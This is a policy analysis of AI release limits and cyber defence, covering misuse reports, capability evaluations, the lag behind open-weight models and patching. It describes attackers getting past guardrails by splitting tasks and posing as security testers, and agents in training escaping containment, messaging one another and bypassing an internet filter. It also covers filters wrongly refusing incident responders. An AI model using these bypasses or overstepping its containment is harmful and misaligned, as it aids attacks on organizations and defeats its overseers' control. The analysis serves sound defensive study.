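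The group got past Claude's guardrails by dividing the operation into small steps that looked legitimate and telling Claude that the work was routine security testing. But because the model was hosted, Anthropic could see the activity. It investigated for ten days, notified the affected organizations and worked with the authorities. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no provider would have been monitoring how it used the model.

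GTG-1002 is therefore better evidence for keeping dangerous models hosted than for withholding them from the public. A trusted-access scheme would have hindered the group further by requiring its members to pass an identity check or take over someone else's account. 24 Kanal's *Отчет Anthropic о злоупотреблениях со стороны Claude раскрывает подробности масштабных кибератак* gives an example of criminals taking over accounts. Members of the ShinyHunters gang scanned 1.8 million Android apps for exposed keys and stole Anthropic customers' keys to AI systems. In one of their break-ins, they took more than a terabyte of data, including bank card and national identity numbers.

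The ShinyHunters case comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes the most notable misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report also covers a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits. CyberScoop highlights Anthropic's conclusion that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. A related paper, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026.

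Anthropic reported no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of distillation. We would expect this if the limits worked, since Mythos went only to vetted users and Fable had unusually strict guardrails. But Fable 5 was on sale for only about nine weeks of the nine months the report covers, and the report includes only misuse that Anthropic noticed. Some criminals may also have had no reason to try Fable because a cheaper model already did what they wanted.

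### What the models can do, and how easily guardrails come off

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking abilities of leading models since 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models that year could do cyber tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience. In 2025, the best models began to complete tasks that usually require ten years' experience or more.

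AISI also estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of the cyber tasks it can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the time horizon doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. Newer models have exceeded that trend. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. The simulated networks have no active defenders, so these results don't show that a model could successfully attack a well-protected company.

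Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, the main guardrail left is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. People who have the parameters can often reverse this training easily, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals with little effort.

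### What a release adds to existing dangers

These cases don't show how much harm a release limit would have prevented, because the attackers might have done the same things another way. Marginal risk is the harm people can do after a release minus the harm they could have done without it, using other models, ordinary hacking tools and their own skills.

The risk added by releasing a model can differ greatly between tasks. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai launched in August. GLM-5.3 developed working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. On this evidence, releasing Mythos after August would have added little to what attackers could already do at that one task.

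The difference seems much larger for attacks with many stages. In tests by the firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 such simulated attacks at least once. In a separate assessment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten. The two sets of tests were not identical, but the results suggest that OpenAI's limits on Astra still keep a significant ability from attackers.

A model can also add to the risk by being cheaper than its rivals. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro on tasks that both solved every time. At advertised prices, Claude cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost 28 cents. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek on tasks within its ability.

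If a developer compares each new model only with the best one already available, every release may look like a small step, but together these steps could still take attackers from apprentice to expert level. It would be safer to also ask whether defenders have caught up with the previous release.

Attackers switch models when one refuses their requests. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* describes a reseller that gave researchers access to Claude in a country where Anthropic does not offer it. Whenever Claude refused a request, the reseller's software sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the reseller returned under new identities within days.

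Hackers who switch models to avoid restrictions often have to accept a weaker one. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, told Bloomberg News that Chinese hackers wanted Western models but had to put much more effort into bypassing their guardrails. Many used DeepSeek instead, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. TeamT5 had recorded no attacks with Kimi K3, a more powerful Chinese model, and thought it was too expensive for the hackers to run. Yet state-linked groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine work to AI. Other factors may have contributed, but the increase suggests that experienced hackers can do a lot of damage without the best model.

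A release limit that keeps a better model from a criminal may prevent a successful attack, at least until he can download such a model, because less capable models can fail. Punto Informatico's *Agente AI con DeepSeek usato per colpire server vulnerabili* describes a Chinese criminal who used DeepSeek to run an agent that chose its own targets. The agent found 84 servers running a program with a known flaw, downloaded an exploit and identified a vulnerable server, but could not break in. It tried another program and failed again.

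### How much time a limit gives defenders

In July 2026, AISI estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. On cyber tasks, two leading Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. In tests of models from most of 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months.

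The shorter lag was measured on 70 narrow tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The tests also included a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 got as far in it as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a Claude model seven months older that had not been the best of its time, so its lag on long attacks was probably more than seven months.

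If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means the best closed models can handle cyber tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open models can. This conversion is rough because AISI measured the lag and the doubling time separately.

A simple example shows how the lag helps defenders. Suppose a developer gives a new model to defenders immediately and keeps it from everyone else. Attackers get a comparable open-weight model only after the lag has passed. Before then, defenders have to find flaws with the new model, fix them and install the patches. Their head start is:

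**head start = lag − time to find, fix and install patches**

The lags in the table are AISI's. The patch times are assumptions.

| Assumed time to find, fix and install patches | Result with a 4-month lag | Result with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead |
| 3 months | 1 month ahead | 4 months ahead |
| 5 months | 1 month behind | 2 months ahead |
| 8 months | 4 months behind | 1 month behind |

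A company that updates all its own servers might need a month, while a hospital with old equipment might need eight. With the lag of six to ten months that AISI measured in 2025, defenders who needed five months would have finished one to five months ahead. With the newer estimate, they would finish somewhere between two months ahead and one month late.

A release limit can still help an organization that finishes patching after attackers get the model. If attackers had the model from the first day, an organization that needed eight months to patch would be exposed for all eight. A limit that delayed attackers' access by four months would halve that period. An organization that patches within a month gains at most a month, because it would have been exposed only until it patched. Slow organizations may therefore gain the most time from release limits, even though they remain exposed once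 attackers have the model.

The example favors release limits because it assumes that no attacker gets into the closed model through a jailbreak or stolen account, and that every defender can use the model from the first day. It also treats each model separately, though a developer may release a stronger one before defenders have dealt with the flaws the last one found.

The lag may change. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large improvements that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3's results suggest that they may do so soon, at least for some tasks. According to The Straits Times, NIST estimated that GLM-5.3 was around four months behind the leading American systems.

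American limits on hosted models don't determine when Chinese developers publish theirs. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for more safety testing, which gave defenders more time without any action by the US government. Governments have more influence over patch times. In September the NSA (2026) published advice on basic security because attackers were using AI to automate break-ins and exploit poor maintenance. In the example, patching a month faster helps as much as lengthening the lag by a month.

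### What the break-ins show about release limits

Release limits are supposed to stop outsiders from misusing a model. No outsider was using OpenAI's agents in the July attack, which came from unreleased models. Delangue argued to CBS News that this discredited release limits, but it shows only that they are insufficient. The attack provides very little evidence about whether they reduce misuse, and cases such as GTG-1002 are more relevant to that question.

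Releasing the research model would not have prevented the attack either, since OpenAI could still have tested it with the guardrails turned down. Delangue blamed engineers' mistakes and compared the attack to the result of putting the wrong product in a dishwasher. If he is right, developers need to run their tests more safely, whichever models they sell.

The 2026 incidents also involved models that outsiders could already use. Nolan reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions in AISI's July tests and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 was available to selected partners, and GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale. AISI had connected both to the internet and switched off important safety filters, so Eurasia Review cautions against reading the result as a failure rate for commercial products. Weak guardrails and internet access seem to matter more here than whether the developer has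 released the model.

Release limits could make internal use more dangerous. Arnold and Llerena expect the models that developers use internally to be usually more capable than public ones, and sometimes to have fewer safeguards. They think the capability gap may grow as developers use AI to speed up their own research. Delaying releases would widen it. A government that limits models by their hacking ability also needs someone to test that ability, often with the safeguards off, as OpenAI was doing in July.

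The number of disclosed incidents is large enough to justify controls on AI training and testing. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorized actions during training or tests between July and October. About half affected an outside party. The author, who co-founded the security company Mitiga, puts the actual number above 80 by his own tally.

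### Controls on internal use

The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA covers how developers should contain agents during training and testing, the kind of work that led to the Hugging Face attack. Several of its practices correspond to specific failures at OpenAI.

The National Law Review lists single-use infrastructure among the recommended controls. If each agent had used its own disposable package store, the agents could not have left messages for one another there. Developers should also pause similar agents after an incident and check whether those agents were involved. OpenAI's on-call staff did not stop the test after the 27 June alert.

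Before restarting, developers should rebuild compromised systems from verified copies and remove any backdoors. They should also check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions. Agents escaped through OpenAI's rebuilt package store within days, and later agents used material that earlier ones had left behind.

According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies recommend that senior leaders approve the level of risk before a test starts or resumes. When OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, its incident-response leaders did not yet have complete information. The agencies also recommend planting "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an agent reaches something outside its limits. They wrote this guidance after seeing how the July attack happened, so it doesn't prove that the practices would stop the next incident.

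TechRadar points out that the guidance's list of things to monitor leaves out accounts, access tokens and other credentials that agents use to identify themselves to a system. The omission is surprising because agents repeatedly used exposed or stolen credentials in 2026. The guidance is also mainly for developers and testers, and gives little advice to the organizations that their agents attack.

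The practices are voluntary, so a developer with no lawsuit or contract to worry about can ignore them. However, The National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably. Insurers may ask about them, and a victim suing for negligence might point to a practice the developer ignored.

Developers have also stopped some of their own work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training in August and a hold on the company's largest planned training run, which OpenAI lifted on 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced a halt to outside cyber evaluations and a several-week pause in riskier kinds of training. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing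 and use of its most capable models with tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

While it lasts, a pause prevents new incidents in the work it covers. Any later benefit depends on what the company fixes during the pause. The September incident came about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, so the earlier fixes were evidently incomplete.

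Outside evaluators could check such fixes if they worked inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting them, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The outsiders who studied the July attack spent six days at OpenAI afterward. An evaluator working there in May might have questioned the agents' message board much earlier. Whether this would help would depend on what evaluators could see and whether they could warn a victim or a government without the company's permission.

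On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

The table sets these measures beside the government's 30-day review and California's SB 53.

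| Measure | How it affects internal use | Is it legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| October practices | Recommends containment, monitoring and checks before restarting | No |
| Developers' pauses | Stop some training or testing for a time | No; each company decides when to restart |
| Embedded evaluators | Let outsiders observe work inside the company | No; the companies have made public promises |
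| White House accord | Covers internal controls and outside audits | No |
| Government review before release | Reportedly limits staff access for up to 30 days | No; developers choose whether to take part |
| California's SB 53 | Requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, including on internal use | Yes; up to $1 million per violation |

The FTC might act against a company that broke a public promise about its safeguards, but that would be a weaker check than a law setting minimum standards for dangerous tests. SB 53 largely leaves developers to write the standards they must follow.

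### Theft of a model that nobody else has

Keeping a model unreleased makes its parameters more valuable to steal, because the model may have abilities that nobody outside the company can use. A thief gains little by stealing an open-weight model that anyone can download.

Theft also removes the defenders' head start. Suppose defenders need three months to find and fix flaws and install the patches, and open-weight models are five months behind closed ones. The defenders would normally finish two months before attackers had a comparable model. If someone steals the closed model on the day the defenders receive it, the attackers have it for three months before the patches are in place. The defenders do even worse if the developer hasn't yet given anyone the model, because they can't begin to look for the flaws it would find. If the developer doesn't notice the theft, the defenders also won't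 know they need to hurry.

A release limit therefore needs strong security around the parameters, against unauthorized use as well as copying. The October guidance warns about "unmonitored inference", which means running a model without supervision. An agent or employee who managed this could misuse the model's full abilities on the developer's own computers, without moving the file. The guidance also advises developers to preserve a model's parameters and earlier versions as evidence after an incident, which adds a security risk because each stored copy needs protection.

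Outsiders can copy some of a hosted model's abilities without its parameters by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Firma Anthropic* reports that Anthropic stopped distillation attempts by seven Chinese AI developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Between May and July 2026, Anthropic counted more than 151 million distillation exchanges from over 3,500 accounts it considered fraudulent.

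If distillation helps Chinese developers catch up, release limits that make distillation harder could lengthen the lag between closed and open-weight models and give defenders more time to install patches. But someone who steals a model's weights doesn't need distillation, so if a developer restricts access to its model but neglects server security, defenders may lose that extra time in a single break-in.

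## Does wider access to models help defenders?

Limits meant to stop attackers can also hinder people investigating an attack, as happened to Hugging Face in July. That incident is the strongest case for giving defenders wider access to models. Defenders also use models to find and repair software flaws, but the case for wider access is less clear there because attackers can use the same models to find the same flaws.

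### How guardrails obstructed Hugging Face's investigation

Hugging Face's staff used AI models to work through the log of more than 17,000 events because they could not do it quickly by hand. Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, both hosted models, refused much of the work, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

Hugging Face's staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* identifies it as a compressed version from the American chipmaker Nvidia. Hugging Face says the staff used it to finish in hours what would usually take days.

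Running the model in-house also protected the company's privacy, because the attackers' data and the credentials the agents had stolen, which the log referred to, never left Hugging Face's systems. If the staff had used a hosted model, they would have sent both to another company. Some organizations would still want their own model for this reason, even if hosted ones never refused a request.

Delangue told CBS News that Hugging Face had defended itself with an open model. The published accounts mostly describe GLM-5.2 reconstructing the attack, which helps in deciding which credentials to replace but is different from stopping an intruder. The analysis also had limits. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a review of the incident for security managers, explains in a post for the training organization SANS that the agents had scattered test code that looked just like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's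 presence. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because its staff could not tell the test code from real rootkits.

Hugging Face did not treat its experience as an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and it sent its feedback to the providers.

### Why a filter mistakes responders for attackers

Incident responders have to show a model the attack they are investigating, so their requests contain the same malicious commands and programs that an attacker's would. According to noze, Hugging Face found that the guardrails treated requests to analyze an exploit like requests to launch one.

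When Fable 5 returned to the market in July, Anthropic published a description of what the model's filters should block. The description sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Analyzing logs, responding to incidents, taking malware apart, installing patches | Allow |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
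| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a network by breaking into it, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block |
| Prohibited | Building ransomware, developing malware, tampering with logs | Block |

Hugging Face's work was benign by this standard. Anthropic says blocks on such work are likely to be false positives caused by the wide safety margin it chose for Fable 5. So the refusals in July were probably errors under Anthropic's own policy. If so, Anthropic could allow more responders' requests without relaxing its rules on writing exploits.

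The errors are hard to remove, though. Anthropic explains that for the riskier tasks, whether work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and who authorized it. A filter can't reliably determine this from the text of a request, because attackers lie. The Chinese group that used Claude Code in 2025 claimed to be doing routine security testing. If a filter accepted every user's claim to be a responder, it would stop very few criminals.

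Like Hugging Face, Lee ran into these filters. In June, CSO reported that Fable 5 had passed his routine incident-response tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, during his first tests. Anthropic said such handovers happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Security workers are a small share of Anthropic's customers, so most of their sessions could be rerouted without raising the overall figure much.

### Have providers made access easier for responders?

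A week after Hugging Face's announcement, SecureWorld reported that Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, believed no leading provider had a verified path for incident responders. That was slightly overstated, because OpenAI already relaxed its guardrails for security workers who proved their identity, and Anthropic had started a similar program by May. But in July Anthropic's program covered only Opus and Sonnet, so joining it would not have eased the filters on Fable.

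Both companies have since widened access. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access program after the attack. Anthropic reorganized its *Cyber Verification Program* on 6 October, and the program now has a "Defense Access" tier that explicitly covers incident response and malware analysis. Individuals and organizations can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The tier includes recent Mythos models, which only Anthropic's chosen partners could use in the spring.

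Applicants need a paid plan and must prove their identity. An individual may have to show a passport or similar document and take a live selfie. Organizations must use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December the tier no longer allows long-lived keys. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data, with exemptions for some organizations, so an approved responder may still have to let Anthropic keep a log full of credentials.

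Although two days is quick for a background check, a company that waited until an attack to apply would probably get its answer after the damage was done. Once inside Hugging Face, the agents needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access. Anthropic warns that even approved users may meet some refusals while it refines the filters. Lee advises companies not to treat a process for requesting exceptions as a substitute for a model they have already tested. That seems right for any organization able to run one.

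### When equal access favors attackers or defenders

Log analysis is an easy case for wider access because it helps attackers very little. Finding software flaws is harder to judge. A defender who finds a flaw must confirm that it is real, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and get users to install it. An attacker must turn a flaw into a working attack, but needs only one flaw that the target hasn't patched.

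Whether wider access helps defenders depends heavily on how many flaws they repair before an attack. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that a new model can find, and an attacker without the model would find two of them. If both sides get the model, they soon find mostly the same 100 flaws. The attacker then has more flaws to use than without the model, unless the defender has repaired at least 98 by the time of the attack. If the defender has repaired 90, the attacker has ten to choose from instead of two.

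The example is unfavorable to defenders because it assumes that attackers can exploit every flaw they find. Most models have been much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. In a May 2026 study, researchers used their ExploitGym test to measure how many of 898 real, already reported flaws models could turn into working attacks. According to the results quoted in Willison (2026), *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times, GPT-5.5 120 times and GPT-5.4 54 times. No other combination of model and agent software reached 15.

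A model that can find flaws but not exploit them favors defenders, because they can repair a flaw without writing an attack. Most models on the market in May were of this kind. The advantage may not last, because by August the open-weight GLM-5.3 was almost as good as Mythos at writing exploits, according to Anthropic's measurements.

Fixing a flaw can also help attackers. Anthropic notes that an attacker can sometimes work out an exploit from a public report of a flaw or from the patch that fixes it. Everyone who hasn't installed the patch is then in more danger. Slow installation therefore becomes more dangerous as the number of patches grows. Uren reports that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects a "vulnerability patch wave", and that CISA was considering giving US government agencies as little as three days, instead of three weeks, to patch flaws that attackers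 are already exploiting.

Whether wider access helps defenders in the long run depends largely on whether the flaws run out. Bobby Holley, the chief technology officer of the Firefox browser, calls the defects "finite" and thinks defenders can eventually find them all, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. If he is right, wide access would bring a dangerous period followed by much safer software. Uren expects a new wave of discoveries with each stronger model. Holley's view is more plausible for a mature program with a well-staffed security team than for software that nobody maintains. Programmers also keep adding code that contains new flaws.

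Restricting the best models may not stop skilled attackers from finding flaws. Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, used older commercial and open-weight models to rediscover flaws that Mythos had found. He relied on software that coordinated the models' work, and he knew such flaws existed, which may have made the search easier. Uren concludes that experts with older models are not far behind novices with the newest ones. The result is also encouraging for defenders who have an expert but can't get Mythos.

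### What Mozilla and the Glasswing partners repaired

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had good results with restricted access. Its engineers first searched the browser's code with Claude Opus 4.6 and fixed 22 security flaws in Firefox 148. They then used an early version of Mythos Preview and fixed 271 in Firefox 150. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, called this "an extraordinary number". The two counts aren't a controlled comparison of the models, because Mozilla may have searched more code or spent longer the second time. Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found any of the flaws it had seen, though the model found them faster.

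Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. One partner, the internet services company Cloudflare, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla's figure of 271 is for flaws repaired rather than found.

Anthropic also used its models to search for vulnerabilities in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the early totals from the company's public tracker, and Anthropic (2026) updated them on 2 November.

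| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws repaired | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share of repaired flaws doubled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported between six and seven new flaws for every one that maintainers were known to repair. By May, some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Anthropic may be missing repairs that nobody announced, and it says some of its unchecked reports may be false alarms. A flaw also counts as repaired once the maintainer releases a patch, even if few users have installed it.

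Companies that fix their own code patch flaws much faster than volunteers do. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security to business customers, they used the tool with Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Opus 4.7 is weaker than Mythos and was already on general sale. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to customers repairing their own code instead of waiting for volunteers. The figure comes from the company selling the tool, but the explanation also fits Mozilla's results. A well-staffed team with a weaker model may gain more security than an overworked volunteer who receives hundreds of reports from a stronger one.

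Outside critics have found problems with Anthropic's numbers. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the dashboard with Anthropic's own detailed list of flaws. The dashboard showed 421 repairs, but the list showed only 202, plus 245 withdrawn findings. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high in severity, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but anyone could repeat his comparison from the public records.

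By June, Schneier had also become more skeptical. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he rejected the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and complained that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Provos's work gives his view some support. But the ExploitGym results concern exploiting flaws rather than finding them, so Mythos could still be unusually dangerous even if other models find flaws just as well.

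### Who is left out

Glasswing began with large companies whose software many others depend on. This made sense because one repair protects everyone who installs it. The Cloud Security Alliance says the program later added about 150 organizations in over 15 countries. That still leaves out nearly every hospital, school and town council. These organizations benefit when their suppliers issue patches, but they couldn't use Mythos to check their own systems or investigate an attack on them.

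Verified access now reaches many more people, including independent researchers and maintainers of small open-source projects, who can join Anthropic's defensive tier with an ordinary paid subscription. But a small organization often has no security staff and hires a firm when something goes wrong. That firm needs Anthropic's approval for its own use and a second approval to serve clients, which takes about a week. Defenders in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell its products can't use the scheme.

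Foreign defenders' access to American models also depends on the American government. When the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic had to withdraw both models from everyone. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the administration to reverse the decision. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organized the letter and complained of a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". A foreign company that builds its defenses around a hosted American model could suddenly lose access for reasons unrelated to its conduct.

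Defenders can use open-weight models without filling in the application forms, and the models can't be withdrawn from people who already have copies. But GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026), and running it requires expensive hardware and skilled staff. One reader of Hugging Face's announcement asked whether a much smaller model would be good enough for victims with less equipment, a question nobody has properly answered. A small organization could pay another company to run an open-weight model, but would then lose the privacy that Hugging Face valued.

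In July, the US administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, according to SiliconANGLE. If it adopted the ban, American defenders could lose access to models such as GLM-5.2.

| Kind of access | Best evidence that it helps | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted to chosen partners | Mozilla's 271 repairs | Most small organizations; companies that the developer or government doesn't approve |
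| Hosted, for verified users | Little published so far; Anthropic's defensive tier dates from October | People in unsupported countries; clients of unapproved firms; anyone who can't share data |
| Hosted, for everyone, with guardrails | More than 2,100 repairs with Claude Security | Defenders whose work triggers the filters |
| Open weights | Hugging Face's analysis of the July attack | Organizations without the hardware or skills |

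The evidence in the table is uneven. Anthropic supplied the figure for Claude Security, and Hugging Face's analysis is a single case reported by a company that distributes open models. None of the evidence measures how many attacks each kind of access prevented or enabled. For now, it supports giving most defenders verified access, with an open-weight model in reserve for organizations that can run one.

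### The positions and the money behind them

Delangue wants as many people as possible to have access to open models. He told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that hosted models are risky to rely on during an attack because they may refuse to examine malicious code or flag the customer's account. His argument that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers is convincing for incident response. For finding flaws, it overlooks the repair backlog, since defenders with the same models as attackers also have to fix the flaws they find.

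In late July, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and other technology executives signed a letter urging the administration to support open models more. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security" at Hugging Face. He also cited a claim that the open-weight Kimi K3 had fixed 15 serious flaws that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. SiliconANGLE traces this claim to one developer's account, so the evidence for it is anecdotal.

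Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, worries that limits on hosted models may make people less safe. Fable 5 passed his article about the attack to a weaker model instead of proofreading it. He also distinguishes between finding a flaw and building a way to exploit it, and suspects the government missed this distinction when it restricted Fable. A rule based on that distinction would let defenders use a model for more of their work than a rule that restricts the whole model.

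Andrew Ng, who founded the online education company DeepLearning.AI, goes further in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), accusing closed developers of stirring up fear to hinder their open competitors. He accepts that models should refuse some requests, such as those for clearly criminal acts, but would put more effort into making people use models responsibly. That is difficult with an open-weight model, because its developer can't see who is using it.

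In May Anthropic made an argument that also supports limits on open weights. It said that if someone released a model as capable as Mythos without strong safeguards, almost anyone could exploit flawed software cheaply. It added that no company, including Anthropic, yet had good enough safeguards. Anthropic was explaining why it had held back its own model and didn't ask for a ban on open ones. But the argument applies more strongly to open models, because users can remove whatever safeguards the developer builds in.

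People who favor limits can also point to the models already available on Hugging Face. According to SecureWorld, ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models there that their publishers had labeled "guardrail-free", and users downloaded them 22 million times in 30 days. These figures come from a company that sells security products, and they don't show what people did with the models. Some of the users were surely defenders tired of refusals.

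Both sides have money at stake. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and Nvidia, its buyer, sells the chips that organizations need to run such models themselves. Nvidia also sells chips to developers of closed models, but would profit from having many customers instead of a few very large ones.

Closed developers would gain if the government restricted their open competitors. Kimi K3 costs about a third as much as Fable 5, according to SiliconANGLE. Sacks has accused the leading closed companies of wanting the government to eliminate open competition, but neither he, in those remarks, nor Ng, in his letter, identifies a bill that the companies lobbied for. Anthropic and OpenAI have also delayed or restricted some of their own best models, which costs them sales but advertises how powerful the models are.
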